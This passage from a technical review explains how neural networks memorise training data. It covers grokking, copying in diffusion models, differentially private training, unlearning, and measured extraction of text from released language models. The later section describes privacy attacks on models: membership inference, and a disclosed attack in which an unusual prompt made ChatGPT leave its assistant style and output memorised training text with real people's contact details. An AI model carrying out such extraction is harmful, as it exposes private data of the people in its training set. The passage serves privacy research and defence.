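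How much of its capacity an adapter uses depends on the training method. With ordinary fine-tuning on written answers, the adapter stored 92% of the bits of two-digit secrets planted in those answers. With reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for its own good answers, it stored none of them, because the model rarely produced a secret by chance and so received no reward for it.

### When a network finds the rule first

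A network with enough capacity to memorise a dataset won't necessarily do so. Song and Ye studied this using grokking, in which a network fits its training examples early but becomes accurate on new ones only much later.

Their task was division in a number system that wraps around at a prime number p. With p = 7, 3 divided by 5 is 2, because 5 × 2 is 10, which is 3 more than 7. Small transformers trained on half of all the possible problems for a given p and were tested on the other half. For each network size and prime, Song and Ye measured two times:

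- **Generalisation time** is the number of passes through the data until the network solves 99% of new problems.
- **Memorisation time** is the number of passes a network of the same size needs to fit 99% of an equally large set of random labels.

The smallest networks learned neither the training problems nor the rule. Medium-sized networks learned both at the same time. Larger networks memorised the training problems first and learned the rule later.

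Surprisingly, networks in the middle group learned the rule without first memorising the training answers, even though they had more than enough capacity to memorise them. With p = 113 there are 6,328 training problems, whose answers carry about 43,000 bits if treated as random. At 0.785 bits per parameter, a network needs about 55,000 parameters to memorise them. Memorisation took longer than generalisation for the middle group, so these networks learned the rule before they had finished memorising the answers.

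Memorisation time depended almost entirely on f, the share of the network's capacity that the random labels would fill:

passes ≈ 12.07 × e^(11.1 f)

The formula gives about 37 passes at f = 0.1 and about 3,100 at f = 0.5. It may help explain why Arpit and colleagues found that noisy data took more passes to fit when examples were added, while Attri and Guth found that it took fewer. Extra examples fill more of the network, which raises the number of passes much more when the network is half full than when it is nearly empty. However, the formula doesn't explain why the number of passes would fall.

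As networks grew, memorisation time fell faster than generalisation time, until the two crossed. Across ten primes, the network size at this crossing ranked the sizes at which grokking began with a correlation of 0.99, but it was about 48% too large. Song and Ye extrapolated that no network of any size would reliably grok for primes above about 168. They then found reliable grokking at 173, 181 and 191 but not at 193, 197 or 199, so a limit did appear, but it was higher than predicted. The constants had to be recalibrated for each task and training recipe.

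Tan, LeJeune and colleagues got the opposite result in their 2023 experiments on wider networks, where larger networks seemed to memorise faster but learn general structure faster still. An arithmetic task has a single rule, which a network either finds or doesn't, whereas photographs and shopping records have many partial patterns that a network can learn early. The hospital's data are more like the second kind. But which process is faster as a network grows depends on the data and the training recipe, and neither experiment settles the question for patient records.

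### Why a perfect diffusion model copies

In a classifier, fitting every training example can be harmless. In an image generator of the diffusion type, a perfect fit means copying.

During training, the model has to estimate an original photograph from a noisy copy. The best estimate is the average of all the photographs that could have produced the noisy picture, each weighted by how likely it is. The training loss allows only the n training photographs x₁, …, xₙ as candidates, so the estimate that minimises it is

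Σ wᵢ xᵢ, with wᵢ proportional to exp(−(distance from the noisy picture to xᵢ)² / 2Δ)

where Δ is the variance of the noise. (The distance allows for a slight fading of the photograph as noise is added.) Suppose Δ is 1, and a noisy picture lies at distance 10 from one photograph and 12 from the next nearest. The weights are e⁻⁵⁰ and e⁻⁷², so the first photograph counts about 3.6 billion times as much as the second, and the estimate is practically identical to it. To generate a picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes it in small steps. As the noise shrinks, one photograph takes over the average, and the result is a copy.

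Avoiding this would take a training set exponentially large in the number of pixels. That is why Urfin and colleagues found that the second descent helps image generators so little, and *Benign Overfitting Does Not Occur in Diffusion Models* (2026) concludes that the overfitting is not benign. In Bartlett and colleagues' linear model, the fitted errors can nearly cancel out in predictions for new patients, but in a diffusion model they always do harm because they pull every generated picture towards the training set.

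### The window before copying begins

Real image generators mostly produce new pictures, so something must stop them from fitting their training data perfectly. Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025) looked for the cause in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*. They trained networks on 128 to 32,768 small greyscale photographs of faces and repeatedly generated 10,000 faces during training. They counted a generated face as a copy if its nearest training photograph was less than a third as far away as the second nearest.

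With 4 million parameters, the network generated good faces after about 100,000 steps, however many photographs it trained on. It began copying training photographs after about 300 steps per photograph in the dataset, which is about 300,000 steps for 1,024 photographs and 2.5 million for 8,192. The network generalises without copying between these two points, and this window widens linearly with the size of the dataset. With fewer than roughly 300 photographs, copying starts before the faces are good.

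Wider networks went through the same stages sooner. Doubling the width halved the times at which the window started and ended, so with 16 million parameters and 8,192 photographs it would run from about 47,000 steps to 1.2 million. A hospital that trained networks of every size for the same number of steps would find more copying in the larger ones. If it halved the number of steps with each doubling of width, size would make no difference to copying, at least over the range tested (1 to 16 million parameters).

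Bonnaire and colleagues also solved a random-features version of the problem, in which a network can't copy its training photographs, however long it trains, if they outnumber its features. Each feature has one trained weight for every pixel, so the limit falls at about one weight per pixel per photograph. Iurada and colleagues could reconstruct training images at this same number of parameters, d × n. In a network with more weights than this, only limited training time prevents copying.

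Favero, Sclocchi and Wyart (2025), in *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing*, found the same proportional law in much larger networks. One had about 500 million parameters and was trained on up to 16,384 images from CIFAR-10. Those images contain about 50 million numbers, so the network had ten times the parameters needed to store them. When training stopped at the end of the window, none of the 32,768 images it generated was a copy of a training image. After 262,144 steps, copies made up 1% of the generated images for the largest training set and up to 100% for smaller ones. A text model with 165 million parameters, which learned to fill in masked characters, followed the same law.

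They also trained two networks on sets of 2,048 faces with no photographs in common and started both from the same noise. The networks generated nearly identical faces until they began copying their training photographs. This similarity is strong evidence that they were learning about faces in general.

Their explanation starts from the exact solution above, which equals the solution for faces in general plus a small correction around each training photograph that pulls nearby pictures towards it. With n photographs, each correction affects only 1/n of the training data, so its training signal is proportional to 1/n and the time the network takes to learn it is proportional to n. The general part doesn't depend on n, and the network learns it early. Favero and colleagues proved a version of this for kernel methods, which approximate very wide networks, and saw the same scaling in small networks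 that learn their own features. *The two clocks and the innovation window* (2026) reports delays nearly proportional to n for diffusion transformers and for GPT models, which generate one token at a time. Larger GPT models again memorised sooner.

When data are scarce, stopping training early enough to prevent copying can also prevent a network from learning some of the data's structure. Favero and colleagues tested this with strings from an artificial grammar with five levels of rules. The network needed about 10,000 training strings to learn all five. With 1,024, it learned the lower levels, but its strings obeyed the top two only once it began to copy. A generator of synthetic patient records trained on too few patients might likewise produce records whose entries are plausible individually but don't fit together, and its records might become realistic only when it reproduces those of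 real patients.

### Disputes about the window

Marion and Wu (2026) argue in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* that the proportional delay largely settles why practical models don't copy much, since large training sets postpone copying beyond any reasonable training budget. They think researchers should now ask what a model learns before copying starts, because existing theories don't explain much about the quality of its images. In their runs on CIFAR-10, with networks of 3 to 201 million parameters, larger networks began to memorise sooner but reached better image quality before that point. More data also improved quality but delayed memorisation, so a simple ratio of capacity to data can't account for both quality and memorisation.

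They also criticise the standard score for image quality, which compares generated images with real ones. The score was almost the same whether the real images were training images or held-out ones, even as the network went from generating new images to copying its training data. The score also worsened and then recovered during training, and nobody has established why.

Bonnaire and colleagues and Favero and colleagues both argue that repeated viewing doesn't cause copying. When every training step used the whole dataset, so that all networks had seen each image equally often at a given step, larger datasets still delayed copying. Favero and colleagues add that the number of steps before copying began hardly depended on how many images each step used. Marion and Wu found instead that, with batches of 16 to 128 images, doubling the batch halved the number of steps before memorisation, as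 one would expect if the number of views mattered. The studies used different optimisers and batch sizes, which may explain the difference. Until someone resolves it, a hospital can't reuse a stopping rule from one training recipe in another, and has to check its own network.

*Generalization, memorization, and overfitting for diffusion models* (2026) analyses very wide networks on high-dimensional data and finds a long intermediate stage after the window ends, in which the network fits its training objective almost perfectly but generates neither realistic data nor training examples.

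Bonnaire and colleagues found that an image generator's loss on its training photographs fell below its loss on new ones well before it produced any copies. Membership attacks use this difference to infer which photographs were in the training set. A generator may therefore reveal whose photographs it trained on even if it has never produced a copy.

### What averages conceal

A model that stores an average of 0.002 bits per token could still have memorised a small fraction of passages in full while storing nothing about most others. Suppose a passage of 1,000 tokens takes 3,000 bits to store beyond what the model knows about language. A capacity of 28.8 billion bits would hold 9.6 million such passages. These would make up only 0.06% of the 15 trillion training tokens, but they could include many people's private letters.

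Morris and colleagues saw this unevenness in a 20-million-parameter model trained on about 65,000 passages of mostly English text. The passages with the rarest words were usually the most memorised. One was a line of Japanese, which the model reproduced in full from a single token. Nearly all of the 20 most memorised passages contained text in languages such as Japanese, Chinese or Hebrew. The long-tail theory predicts this, since a model can't learn to predict Japanese text from English text.

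Rare examples aren't always memorised first, however. *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples* (2026) reports that, in an artificial dataset without duplicates, the model copied more typical examples sooner. Fragments of examples appeared before any complete copy. A typical example shares most of its fragments with others, so a network may need to learn less to assemble it. The study measured when a generator first outputs an example, whereas the other experiments measured how much an example's presence in training changed the model. A generator may therefore reproduce typical patients' records first, while unusual patients remain the easiest to identify with a membership attack.

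Repetition also affects how much a model stores from each text, but Morris and colleagues removed duplicates, so their figures don't measure this effect. In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, when seven-eighths of the training tokens were junk and each useful fact appeared 100 times, the models stored 20 times less useful knowledge than they did without the junk. When each fact appeared 1,000 times, they stored only 1.3 times less. Adding a special token to the start of the useful text cut the loss at 100 exposures from a factor of 20 to 2, because the models learned to prioritise that source.

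A private detail that appears once in a huge dataset probably leaves little trace in the model, like the canary that Carlini and colleagues inserted once into Smart Compose's training data. But some passages appear thousands of times in web data, and a consent form or leaked customer list that many sites have copied gets far more than an average share of the model's capacity. Total capacity limits how many such records a model can hold, but it doesn't protect any particular record.

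## Interventions that prevent or remove memorisation

A hospital that wants to protect every patient has to limit memorisation during training or remove it afterwards. Either intervention also tests whether memorisation helps the network predict new cases. If the network predicts them just as well without memorisation, the memorisation was a side effect of training. If it does worse, researchers can see what memorisation contributed by looking at which predictions got worse.

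### Training with a limit on each record

The standard way to train a network with differential privacy is differentially private gradient descent. In ordinary training, each record has a gradient, a list of numbers that gives the direction in which to move the parameters to reduce the loss on that record. The network moves in the average direction of a batch of records. De, Berrada and colleagues (2022), in *Unlocking High-Accuracy Differentially Private Image Classification through Scale*, describe how the private version differs:

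1. Draw a random batch of about B records, with the same chance for every record.
2. Calculate each record's gradient separately.
3. Clip the gradients. If one is longer than a fixed length C, shrink it to length C. (The length is the square root of the sum of the squared numbers.)
4. Add up the clipped gradients, then add random noise to every number in the total, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σC.
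5. Divide by B and move the parameters in that direction.
6. Calculate how much of the privacy budget, the total ε, the steps so far have used up. Stop when it runs out.

Clipping limits how much one patient's data can change the network's weights in a single step, and the added noise hides a change of that size. With more noise, each step uses less of the privacy budget, so the network can train for more steps. The privacy accounting assumes the worst case, in which the attacker sees every intermediate version of the network.

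Many researchers expected this method to work badly for large networks, because every parameter receives noise. Suppose the hospital uses batches of 400 patients, with C = 1 and σ = 2. Each parameter then receives noise of about 2/400 = 0.005 per step. The total length of the noise is about 0.5 for a network with 10,000 parameters and 5 for one with a million. The average clipped gradient has length at most 1, so the noise in the larger network would be at least five times as long as the signal. Researchers therefore designed small networks for private training, or used fixed, hand-designed features.

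### Large image classifiers under private training

De and colleagues found that large networks do well under differentially private training if the training recipe suits it. They trained 16-layer and 40-layer versions of the same image classifier on CIFAR-10 and measured test accuracy at several privacy budgets.

| Privacy budget (ε) | 16 layers | 40 layers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56.8% | 56.4% |
| 2 | 64.9% | 65.9% |
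| 4 | 71.9% | 73.5% |
| 8 | 79.5% | 81.4% |

The previous best result at a privacy budget similar to the last row's was 71.7%, from a nine-layer network. The deeper network does worse only at the smallest budget. Deep networks learn more slowly under noise, so a small budget runs out before they can overtake shallow ones.

Most of the improvement came from changes to the training recipe. In a separate test at ε = 8, five changes raised the 40-layer network's accuracy on held-out images from 50.8% to 79.7%. One replaced batch normalisation, which mixes information between records and so invalidates the privacy calculation. Another averaged the gradients of 16 altered copies of each image before clipping, which does not weaken the privacy guarantee because each image still contributes only one clipped gradient.

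The final network in that test was 81.5% accurate on its training images, so the generalisation gap was under 2 points. By Feldman's identity, the average memorisation score was about 0.02. The same design fits its training images almost perfectly under ordinary training, so private training kept a heavily over-parameterised network from using its spare capacity.

The private network's accuracy on new images was about 14 points lower than the 95% that the 40-layer network reaches without privacy. The missing memorisation does not account for all of this loss, because the noise also slows the learning of common patterns, and the private network got almost a fifth of its own training images wrong.

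Pretraining a network on images without privacy recovers most of the accuracy lost to private training. After ordinary pretraining on ImageNet, private fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 gave 94.8% accuracy at ε = 1 and 96.6% at ε = 8. On ImageNet, a network trained privately from scratch reached 32.4% at ε = 8. One pretrained on 4 billion labelled images reached 86.7%, compared with 88.5% when fine-tuned without privacy. This fits Brown and colleagues' point that prior knowledge of a population can substitute for memorising its members. But the privacy guarantee covers only the fine-tuning data, so it does not protect people who appear in the 4 billion pretraining images.

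### How much protection a budget of 8 gives

At ε = 8 the guarantee alone is weak. Since e⁸ is about 2,981, it allows an attack with a false positive rate of 0.01% to find 30% of members. De and colleagues tested how much their training actually leaked by attacking it. They trained 500,000 small networks on handwritten digits plus one blank image, and another 500,000 on the digits alone, then tried to tell the two groups apart from the loss on the blank image.

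With 60,000 training digits, the attacker's advantage was 0.06 at ε = 1 and 0.31 at ε = 8. With 100 digits, it was 0.13 and 0.67. The guarantee allows about 0.46 at ε = 1 and nearly 1 at ε = 8, so measured leakage was below the theoretical limit. The blank image is an extreme outlier, and most patients would be safer. Still, an advantage of 0.67 is a poor result for a method described as private. The results suggest that small datasets expose outliers more at the same nominal privacy budget.

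De and colleagues chose their training settings by trying many of them on the same data, and didn't count the privacy loss from those trials, which a hospital training on patient records would have to include.

### Private training on medical images

Photographs of frogs and trucks are unlike the patient data that differentially private training is meant to protect. In *Rethinking Benchmarks for Differentially Private Image Classification*, Mokhtari, Kodeiri and colleagues (2026) repeated the tests on chest X-rays and on photographs of the retina, which doctors use to grade eye damage from diabetes. They scored the networks on a scale where guessing gets 50% and ranking patients perfectly gets 100%.

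The recipe didn't transfer reliably to medical images. Training on several altered copies of each image mostly helped on the X-rays and mostly hurt on the retinal images. Large public datasets also helped less on both kinds of image. One very large network classified CIFAR-10 photographs almost perfectly without training on any images from that dataset, but it scored 59.1% on X-rays and 50.7% on retinal images.

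On the retinal images, the best approach was to pretrain on ImageNet and then fine-tune every layer privately. This scored 69.3% at ε = 1, 79.2% at ε = 3 and 80.8% at ε = 8, compared with 83.6% without privacy. The strongest protection, ε = 1, therefore lowered the score by about 14 points, and the weakest, ε = 8, by about 3. Even the score without privacy is well below the 95.1% that the best non-private system has reached.

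### Why the noise need not grow with the network

Bombari and Mondelli (2024), in *Privacy for Free in the Overparameterized Regime*, explained how a model can gain parameters without losing accuracy to the noise. They studied the random-features model and proved that, for n examples of d numbers each, private and ordinary gradient descent differ in test error by at most about

d/(nε) + √(d/n) + √(n/d^(3/2))

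ignoring constants and logarithms. The number of parameters p doesn't appear. The theorem requires p to be at least about n², and n to be much larger than d but much smaller than d^(3/2).

Their training settings show why p cancels. A wider model has longer gradients, so the clipping length has to grow as √p. But it also learns faster, so training time can shrink in proportion to d/p, and a shorter run needs less noise overall. After training, the noise in each parameter is about d/(nε√p). A prediction sums p of these errors, each multiplied by a feature of roughly size 1. Independent errors partly cancel, so their sum is about √p times a single error, which is d/(nε) however wide the model is.

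The privacy is "free" because there is more data than the problem requires. In this range of n, the test error of ordinary training levels off, so about d examples are enough to reach that level and the rest can offset the accuracy lost to private training. The ordinary model fits every training label exactly and the private one doesn't, yet they predict about equally well, so memorisation was a side effect in this problem. But the problem has no rare types whose labels a model could learn only by memorising them, so it doesn't test Feldman's theory.

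The theorem also concerns very large problems. For CIFAR-10 with ε = 1, its three terms are about 0.06, 0.25 and 0.54, which are too large to guarantee much even before including the constants and logarithms. The hospital's 4,000 records of 50 measurements are outside the theorem's range because 4,000 exceeds 50^(3/2), which is about 354.

The experiments used networks of more ordinary size, and their results agree with the theory. Two-layer networks trained privately on MNIST digits became more accurate as they grew to about 100,000 parameters, and accuracy then stayed level up to about 10 million. On synthetic data, ordinary training produced the usual double-descent peak in test error where the number of parameters equalled the number of examples, while private training produced no peak and improved steadily with size. The best number of training steps fell as the model grew. Tan and colleagues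 likewise found that wider networks did better only when they stopped training them earlier.

### What happens without clipping

Ye, Zhu and colleagues, in *Initialization Matters*, seem to find the opposite, that width always hurts privacy. They analysed training with noise but no clipping, and measured privacy loss by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Here, this is the average strength of evidence that someone watching the whole training run would gain about whether a particular record was in the data.

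For a simplified network with L layers, m units in each hidden layer, d inputs and o outputs, they proved that the loss is at most

o × m × (L − 1 + d/m) / 2^(L−1) × 2T/(n²σ²)

where T is the training time and σ the noise. This holds for the LeCun initialisation, a common rule for choosing the random starting parameters. Under the He initialisation, which starts with larger values, the bound is the same without the division by 2^(L−1). Doubling a large width roughly doubles both bounds. If m equals d, going from 5 layers to 10 makes the LeCun bound 16 times smaller and the He bound twice as large.

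In experiments on photographs of cars and planes, privacy loss grew with width under every initialisation tested. Adding depth reduced privacy loss only beyond about eight layers, when the initial weights were small and training had run for 20 passes through the data. After 50 passes, privacy loss grew with depth under every initialisation.

Clipping explains why the two results are compatible. With clipping, no record can move the network by more than C, so the privacy guarantee is the same at every width and any harm from width appears as lower accuracy. Without clipping, a wider network has larger gradients, so each record can move it further. Ye and colleagues' result is therefore a reason to clip, but it doesn't show that a wide network is a bad choice for private training.

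### A private language model

*VaultGemma* (2025) describes a language model with one billion parameters that Google trained with differential privacy from the start, on a dataset of 13 trillion tokens. The guarantee is ε ≤ 2 with δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, so an attack with a false positive rate of 0.1% can identify at most about 0.74% of the members of the training set.

The guarantee protects a single sequence of 1,024 tokens, not a person or a fact that appears in many sequences. Some documents appear up to seven times in the training mixture, and each copy counts separately. For text that appears seven times, the guaranteed limit is ε = 14, which is practically no limit.

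VaultGemma's developers tested memorisation by giving the model 50 tokens from each of about a million training samples and checking whether it produced the next 50. They counted a continuation as memorised if it matched exactly or differed by at most 10%. Every earlier Gemma model reproduced some of its training text, but VaultGemma reproduced none that they could detect. The test can't rule out membership inference, but the model's differential privacy guarantee limits that too.

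The loss of ability was uneven. The table gives scores in per cent.

| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3, similar size, not private | GPT-2, 1.5 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |
| Choosing a sensible continuation (HellaSwag) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| Easier school science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| Questions about social situations (SIQA) | 46.2 | 49.3 | not reported |

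VaultGemma scored almost three quarters lower than Gemma 3 on trivia, but only 3 points lower on social situations. Memorisation should matter most for trivia, because a model can't work out from general patterns who won a particular prize. Gemma 3 also has a newer design and training recipe, which may account for some of the difference.

*The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues, 2026) compares VaultGemma with the two-billion-parameter Gemma 2, which was trained on the same data mixture. Each model wrote encyclopaedia articles from their titles, and another language model checked the claims against the real Wikipedia articles. On science topics, 39.5% of VaultGemma's claims were right, compared with 50.3% for Gemma 2. GPT-2 scored 39.1%, although its training ended before any of those articles existed. Some of the gap between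 VaultGemma and Gemma 2 may be due to size, since Gemma 2 is twice as large.

The private model generated wrong facts instead of leaving out the ones it failed to learn. Ramesh and colleagues suggest that this happens because the noise spreads the model's probability over many possible next words, including false ones. They saw this spreading in another model, GPT-J, which they fine-tuned privately, but they didn't show that it causes the errors.

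### Who pays for privacy

Differential privacy limits how much a network can learn from a few examples, so accuracy can fall most for patients with rare conditions. Suppose the hospital trains with ε = 1, and networks trained without any patients who have the metabolic disorder predict such a patient's outcome correctly 10% of the time. Including one patient with the disorder in the training data can raise the chance of a correct prediction to at most 27%. With two patients the limit is 74%, and with three it is 96%, because each additional patient multiplies the factor by which a probability can change by e. The single-patient limit applies to every algorithm that satisfies differential privacy with ε = 1.

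Actual private training falls well short of these limits. Ramesh and colleagues trained GPT-2 for 15 passes on invented facts, such as the capital of a fictional country, with each fact appearing between 1 and 60 times per pass. Without noise, the model learned facts that appeared once per pass. At ε = 30 it learned only those that appeared 60 times per pass, and at ε = 13 or below it learned none, even those it had seen 900 times in total. The thresholds are rough because only five facts were tested at each frequency, but they suggest that a hospital can't count on private training to learn a disorder from three patients, even though the definition permits it.

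Studies of demographic groups have found similar results. In *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy* (2019), Bagdasaryan, Poursaeed and Shmatikov found that private training generally reduced accuracy more for under-represented groups, and that a private classifier of gender from photographs was much less accurate on black faces than on white ones. Suriyakumar and colleagues (2021) found that large demographic groups had a disproportionate influence on private models in clinical prediction tasks. Clipping probably contributes. A network tends to predict unusual patients badly, so their gradients are large and clipping shrinks them more, which limits what the network learns from those patients.

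*Differentially Private Random Feature Model* (2024) fits the training data exactly, using a model with more random features than examples, then adds noise to the finished parameters. The noise adds a similar amount of error for all groups, because that error depends on the length of each person's feature vector, and the random features make these lengths nearly equal. This is evidence that noise need not increase error most for small groups, but the method doesn't remove the limit on what any private model can learn from one person.

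### Making a trained network forget

A hospital that has already trained its network without privacy may have to remove a patient who withdraws consent. Unlearning means changing a trained network so that it forgets particular records, without training it again from scratch. Alon and Dar (2025), in *How Does Overparameterization Affect Machine Unlearning of Deep Neural Networks?*, tested whether this is harder in large networks. In one experiment, networks of many widths had to forget 200 CIFAR-10 images. They tuned each method separately at every width, using three methods:

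- **SCRUB** trains a copy of the network to imitate the original on the images it may keep and to disagree with it on the images it should forget.
- **NegGrad** continues ordinary training on the images to keep, while pushing the loss up on the images to forget.
- **L1 sparsity** trains only on the images to keep, with a penalty that drives many parameters to zero.

They tested two goals for making a network forget some of its training images. For privacy, the network should make errors on the forgotten images as often as on new images of the same classes, so that an attacker can't tell them apart. To remove the influence of harmful examples, it should make errors on the forgotten images as often as possible.

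Networks wide enough to fit every training image gave the best balance between forgetting and accuracy on new images. To find out why, Alon and Dar compared each network's predictions before and after unlearning, at thousands of points near the forgotten images and far from them. Wide networks could change their predictions near a forgotten image and leave the rest almost unchanged. Narrow networks changed their predictions less near the forgotten images and more elsewhere than wide networks did.

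L1 sparsity was the exception, because it failed to make wide networks misclassify the images they were meant to forget. This failure is little evidence of whether it removed memorisation, since a network that had never trained on a typical photograph of a frog would still classify it as a frog.

The privacy results have two weaknesses. First, Alon and Dar's attack used only the loss and was measured by average accuracy, and attacks of this kind miss the most exposed records. Second, they ran it only on the forgotten images. Carlini and colleagues found in the onion experiment that deleting some records exposes others, so a hospital that deletes some patients' records would also need to check the remaining ones.

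Distillation trains a second network to copy the first one's outputs. A hospital could do this with public data and release only the copy, which would not have trained on any patient records. Lukasik and colleagues found that distillation lowers memorisation scores, but in *Students Parrot Their Teachers* (2023), Jagielski and colleagues found that it gives only limited privacy on its own. Their attacks on distilled copies could still identify records that the original networks had trained on, because the originals' outputs on other inputs contain information about their training data.

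### Whether memorisation has its own place in the network

If a network stored its training examples in parameters that it didn't need for anything else, deleting those parameters would remove the examples without affecting anything else it had learned. Pruning is a crude version of this. It removes the parameters that seem to matter least, usually those closest to zero, and then trains the rest a little more to recover accuracy.

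Evidence conflicts on whether pruning reduces privacy leakage. Wang and colleagues (2020) found in *Against Membership Inference Attack* that a pruned network could resist membership attacks while staying about as accurate. Yuan and Zhang (2022) found in *Membership Inference Attacks and Defenses in Neural Network Pruning* that pruning can make attacks easier. They attribute this to the extra training, in which the network sees the same records again with fewer parameters. A network can therefore lose capacity and leak more, which suggests that the leakage does not come from the parameters that pruning removes.

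A more direct test is to identify the parameters responsible for privacy leakage. According to AlphaGalileo's *New Approach Finds Privacy Vulnerability and Performance Are Intertwined*, Xingli Fang and Jung-Eun Kim of North Carolina State University found that only a few parameters account for much of a network's vulnerability to membership inference, and that these are also among the most important for accuracy. Modifying those parameters and fine-tuning the network still improved the balance between privacy and accuracy, so the two can be partly separated. But the overlap is evidence against the idea that memorised records are stored in parameters the network doesn't otherwise need.

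In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo and colleagues (2025) found a cleaner separation by examining directions in the parameters, each a combination of many parameters, instead of individual parameters. The curvature of a direction is how sharply the loss rises when the parameters move along it. A mechanism that many examples share has high average curvature, because disturbing it raises the loss on all of them. A direction used for one memorised passage has low average curvature, because moving along it greatly raises the loss on that passage but barely changes the loss on others. Merullo and colleagues removed the low-curvature directions from language models without using information about which passages the models had memorised.

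The edited models recited far less of their training text. Their logical reasoning held up, as did their ability to answer factual questions when given a text containing the answer. They became consistently worse at arithmetic and at recalling facts without a text. Merullo and colleagues suggest that these two abilities rely on specialised directions that few other tasks use.

VaultGemma shows a similar pattern, although its developers prevented memorisation, whereas Merullo and colleagues removed it. In both cases, recall of facts suffered most, and abilities that draw on widely shared patterns suffered less. The agreement between two very different interventions is fairly good evidence that memorisation is partly separable from general ability, and that a model's knowledge of rare facts, like its recitation of private text, depends more on memorisation than on that ability.

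A large network therefore has spare capacity in the sense that it can change its answer for one image with little effect on the others, as the unlearning experiments found. But the network still uses that capacity for things that some users want. Removing it from the hospital's network would probably leave the predictions for typical heart-failure patients intact. But if the correct prediction for the next patient with the metabolic disorder depends on the 34-year-old's record, the network would probably get that prediction wrong.

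## Measurements on large released models

A language model is trained to predict every token of its training text, whereas a classifier predicts one label per training example. If each token counts as an example, large language models aren't over-parameterised. OLMo 2 1B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, has a billion parameters and was trained on about 4 trillion tokens, or 4,000 per parameter. Morris and colleagues measured a storage capacity of 3.6 bits per parameter, which would let OLMo 2 1B store about a thousandth of a bit per token. Even so, researchers have recovered email addresses, poems and an entire novel from released models.

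### Recovering training text

In 2021, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues generated text with GPT-2 and searched the web by hand for matches. They confirmed about 600 memorised sequences, roughly 0.00001% of the training data according to *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023). *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* reports much higher figures from prompting models with real training text. Many models complete roughly 1% of their training data when given about 50 tokens of context. The share rises with model size, the number of times the text appears in the training data, and prompt length.

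The two figures differ by a factor of 100,000. Either models reproduce far more training text when prompted with some of it, or the early attack extracted more training text than anyone could confirm by hand. Nasr and colleagues tested this on nine models with public training data. They generated a billion tokens from each model using short prompts, and automatically searched the training data for exact matches of at least 50 tokens. Shorter matches could be coincidence. New articles shared up to 25 tokens in a row with older web text, even without quotations, so they doubled that length to be safe.

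Copied strings made up 0.16% to 1.4% of the generated tokens, and each model produced 365,000 to 2.9 million distinct ones. Slow checking had therefore been the main limit on the early attack. Several hundred billion tokens generated by GPT-Neo 6B, a model with 6 billion parameters, contained about 35% of the strings that the model was known to complete when prompted with training text. The output also contained memorised strings that the prompting test had missed, so neither method finds every memorised string.

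The same team then tested gpt-3.5-turbo, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. With ordinary prompts, only 0.02% of its output belonged to strings copied from a 9-terabyte collection of web text. For gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a related model that continues text instead of chatting, the figure was at least 0.852%. An unusual prompt made the chatbot abandon its assistant style and copy training text about 150 times as often, which showed that training it as an assistant had changed what it produced by default but left the memorised text in place. For $200, the team recovered more than 10,000 distinct passages, some with contact details of real people. The method worked on no other commercial model they tried, and they told OpenAI about it before publishing.

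### Larger models of the same family

Nasr and colleagues also compared models of different sizes within several families. The table gives the number of distinct 50-token strings that each model copied in a billion tokens of output.

| Family | Parameters (billions) | Distinct copied strings | Growth in parameters | Growth in strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 7 → 65 | 628,000 → 2,935,000 | 9.3× | 4.7× |
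| OPT | 1.3 → 6.7 | 39,000 → 109,000 | 5.2× | 2.8× |
| Falcon | 7 → 40 | 102,000 → 200,000 | 5.7× | 2.0× |
| RedPajama | 3 → 7 | 1,597,000 → 2,900,000 | 2.3× | 1.8× |
| GPT-Neo | 1.3 → 6 | 365,000 → 591,000 | 4.6× | 1.6× |
| Pythia | 1.4 → 6.9 | 811,000 → 1,281,000 | 4.9× | 1.6× |

In every family the larger model copied more strings, but the number of copied strings grew more slowly than the number of parameters. Differences between families were often bigger than differences within them. Mistral 7B copied 13 times as many strings as Falcon 7B, which is the same size. Length of training probably explains part of the difference. The OPT models trained for less time than is usual for their size and copied little, while the LLaMA models trained for longer and copied more.

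Comparing models on a fixed amount of output can also understate the difference between small and large models. Pythia 1.4B at first seemed to have memorised more than GPT-Neo 6B, but it began to repeat the same strings sooner, and with enough output the larger model produced more distinct memorised strings.

Larger models also memorise faster. In *Memorization Without Overfitting* (2022), Tirumala, Markosyan and colleagues trained language models with 125 million to 13 billion parameters and counted a token as memorised if it was the model's top prediction. On 103 million tokens of Wikipedia text, larger models needed fewer passes to memorise 90% of the tokens. They also memorised more before their error on held-out text started to rise, and they forgot less as training continued. The models memorised nouns and numbers first, which is bad for privacy because these include names and phone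 numbers. Putting a unique label at the start of each passage sped up memorisation, so a record number at the top of every discharge letter might do the same.

All of those models had more parameters than the Wikipedia text had tokens, whereas most released models have fewer parameters than training tokens. Tirumala and colleagues also trained on 39 billion tokens, and larger models again reached a given accuracy in fewer updates. That result is harder to interpret, because a better model also predicts more tokens correctly in text it has never seen.

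Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, separated memorisation from general skill. They used the Pythia models, a research family in which every size trained on the same text, and compared versions saved at different points in training. For example, the logarithm of a passage's probability might rise from −300 to −280 once the model has trained on it, while the average for passages held out of training rises from −305 to −290. General improvement would then account for 15 of the 20-point gain, and training on the passage for the other 5. Lesci and colleagues calculated this effect for groups of passages because the estimate for any one passage is too noisy.

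The immediate effect of training on a passage grew with model size, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. The effect faded as training continued and levelled off after about 25,000 steps. Larger models retained more of it, and the 70-million-parameter model retained no measurable effect. Text from near the end of training had the strongest effect on the finished models. The pattern of memorisation in the largest model correlated at 0.80 with that in the 410-million-parameter model, but at only 0.24 with that in the smallest, so developers could use a moderately small model to forecast what a large one will retain.

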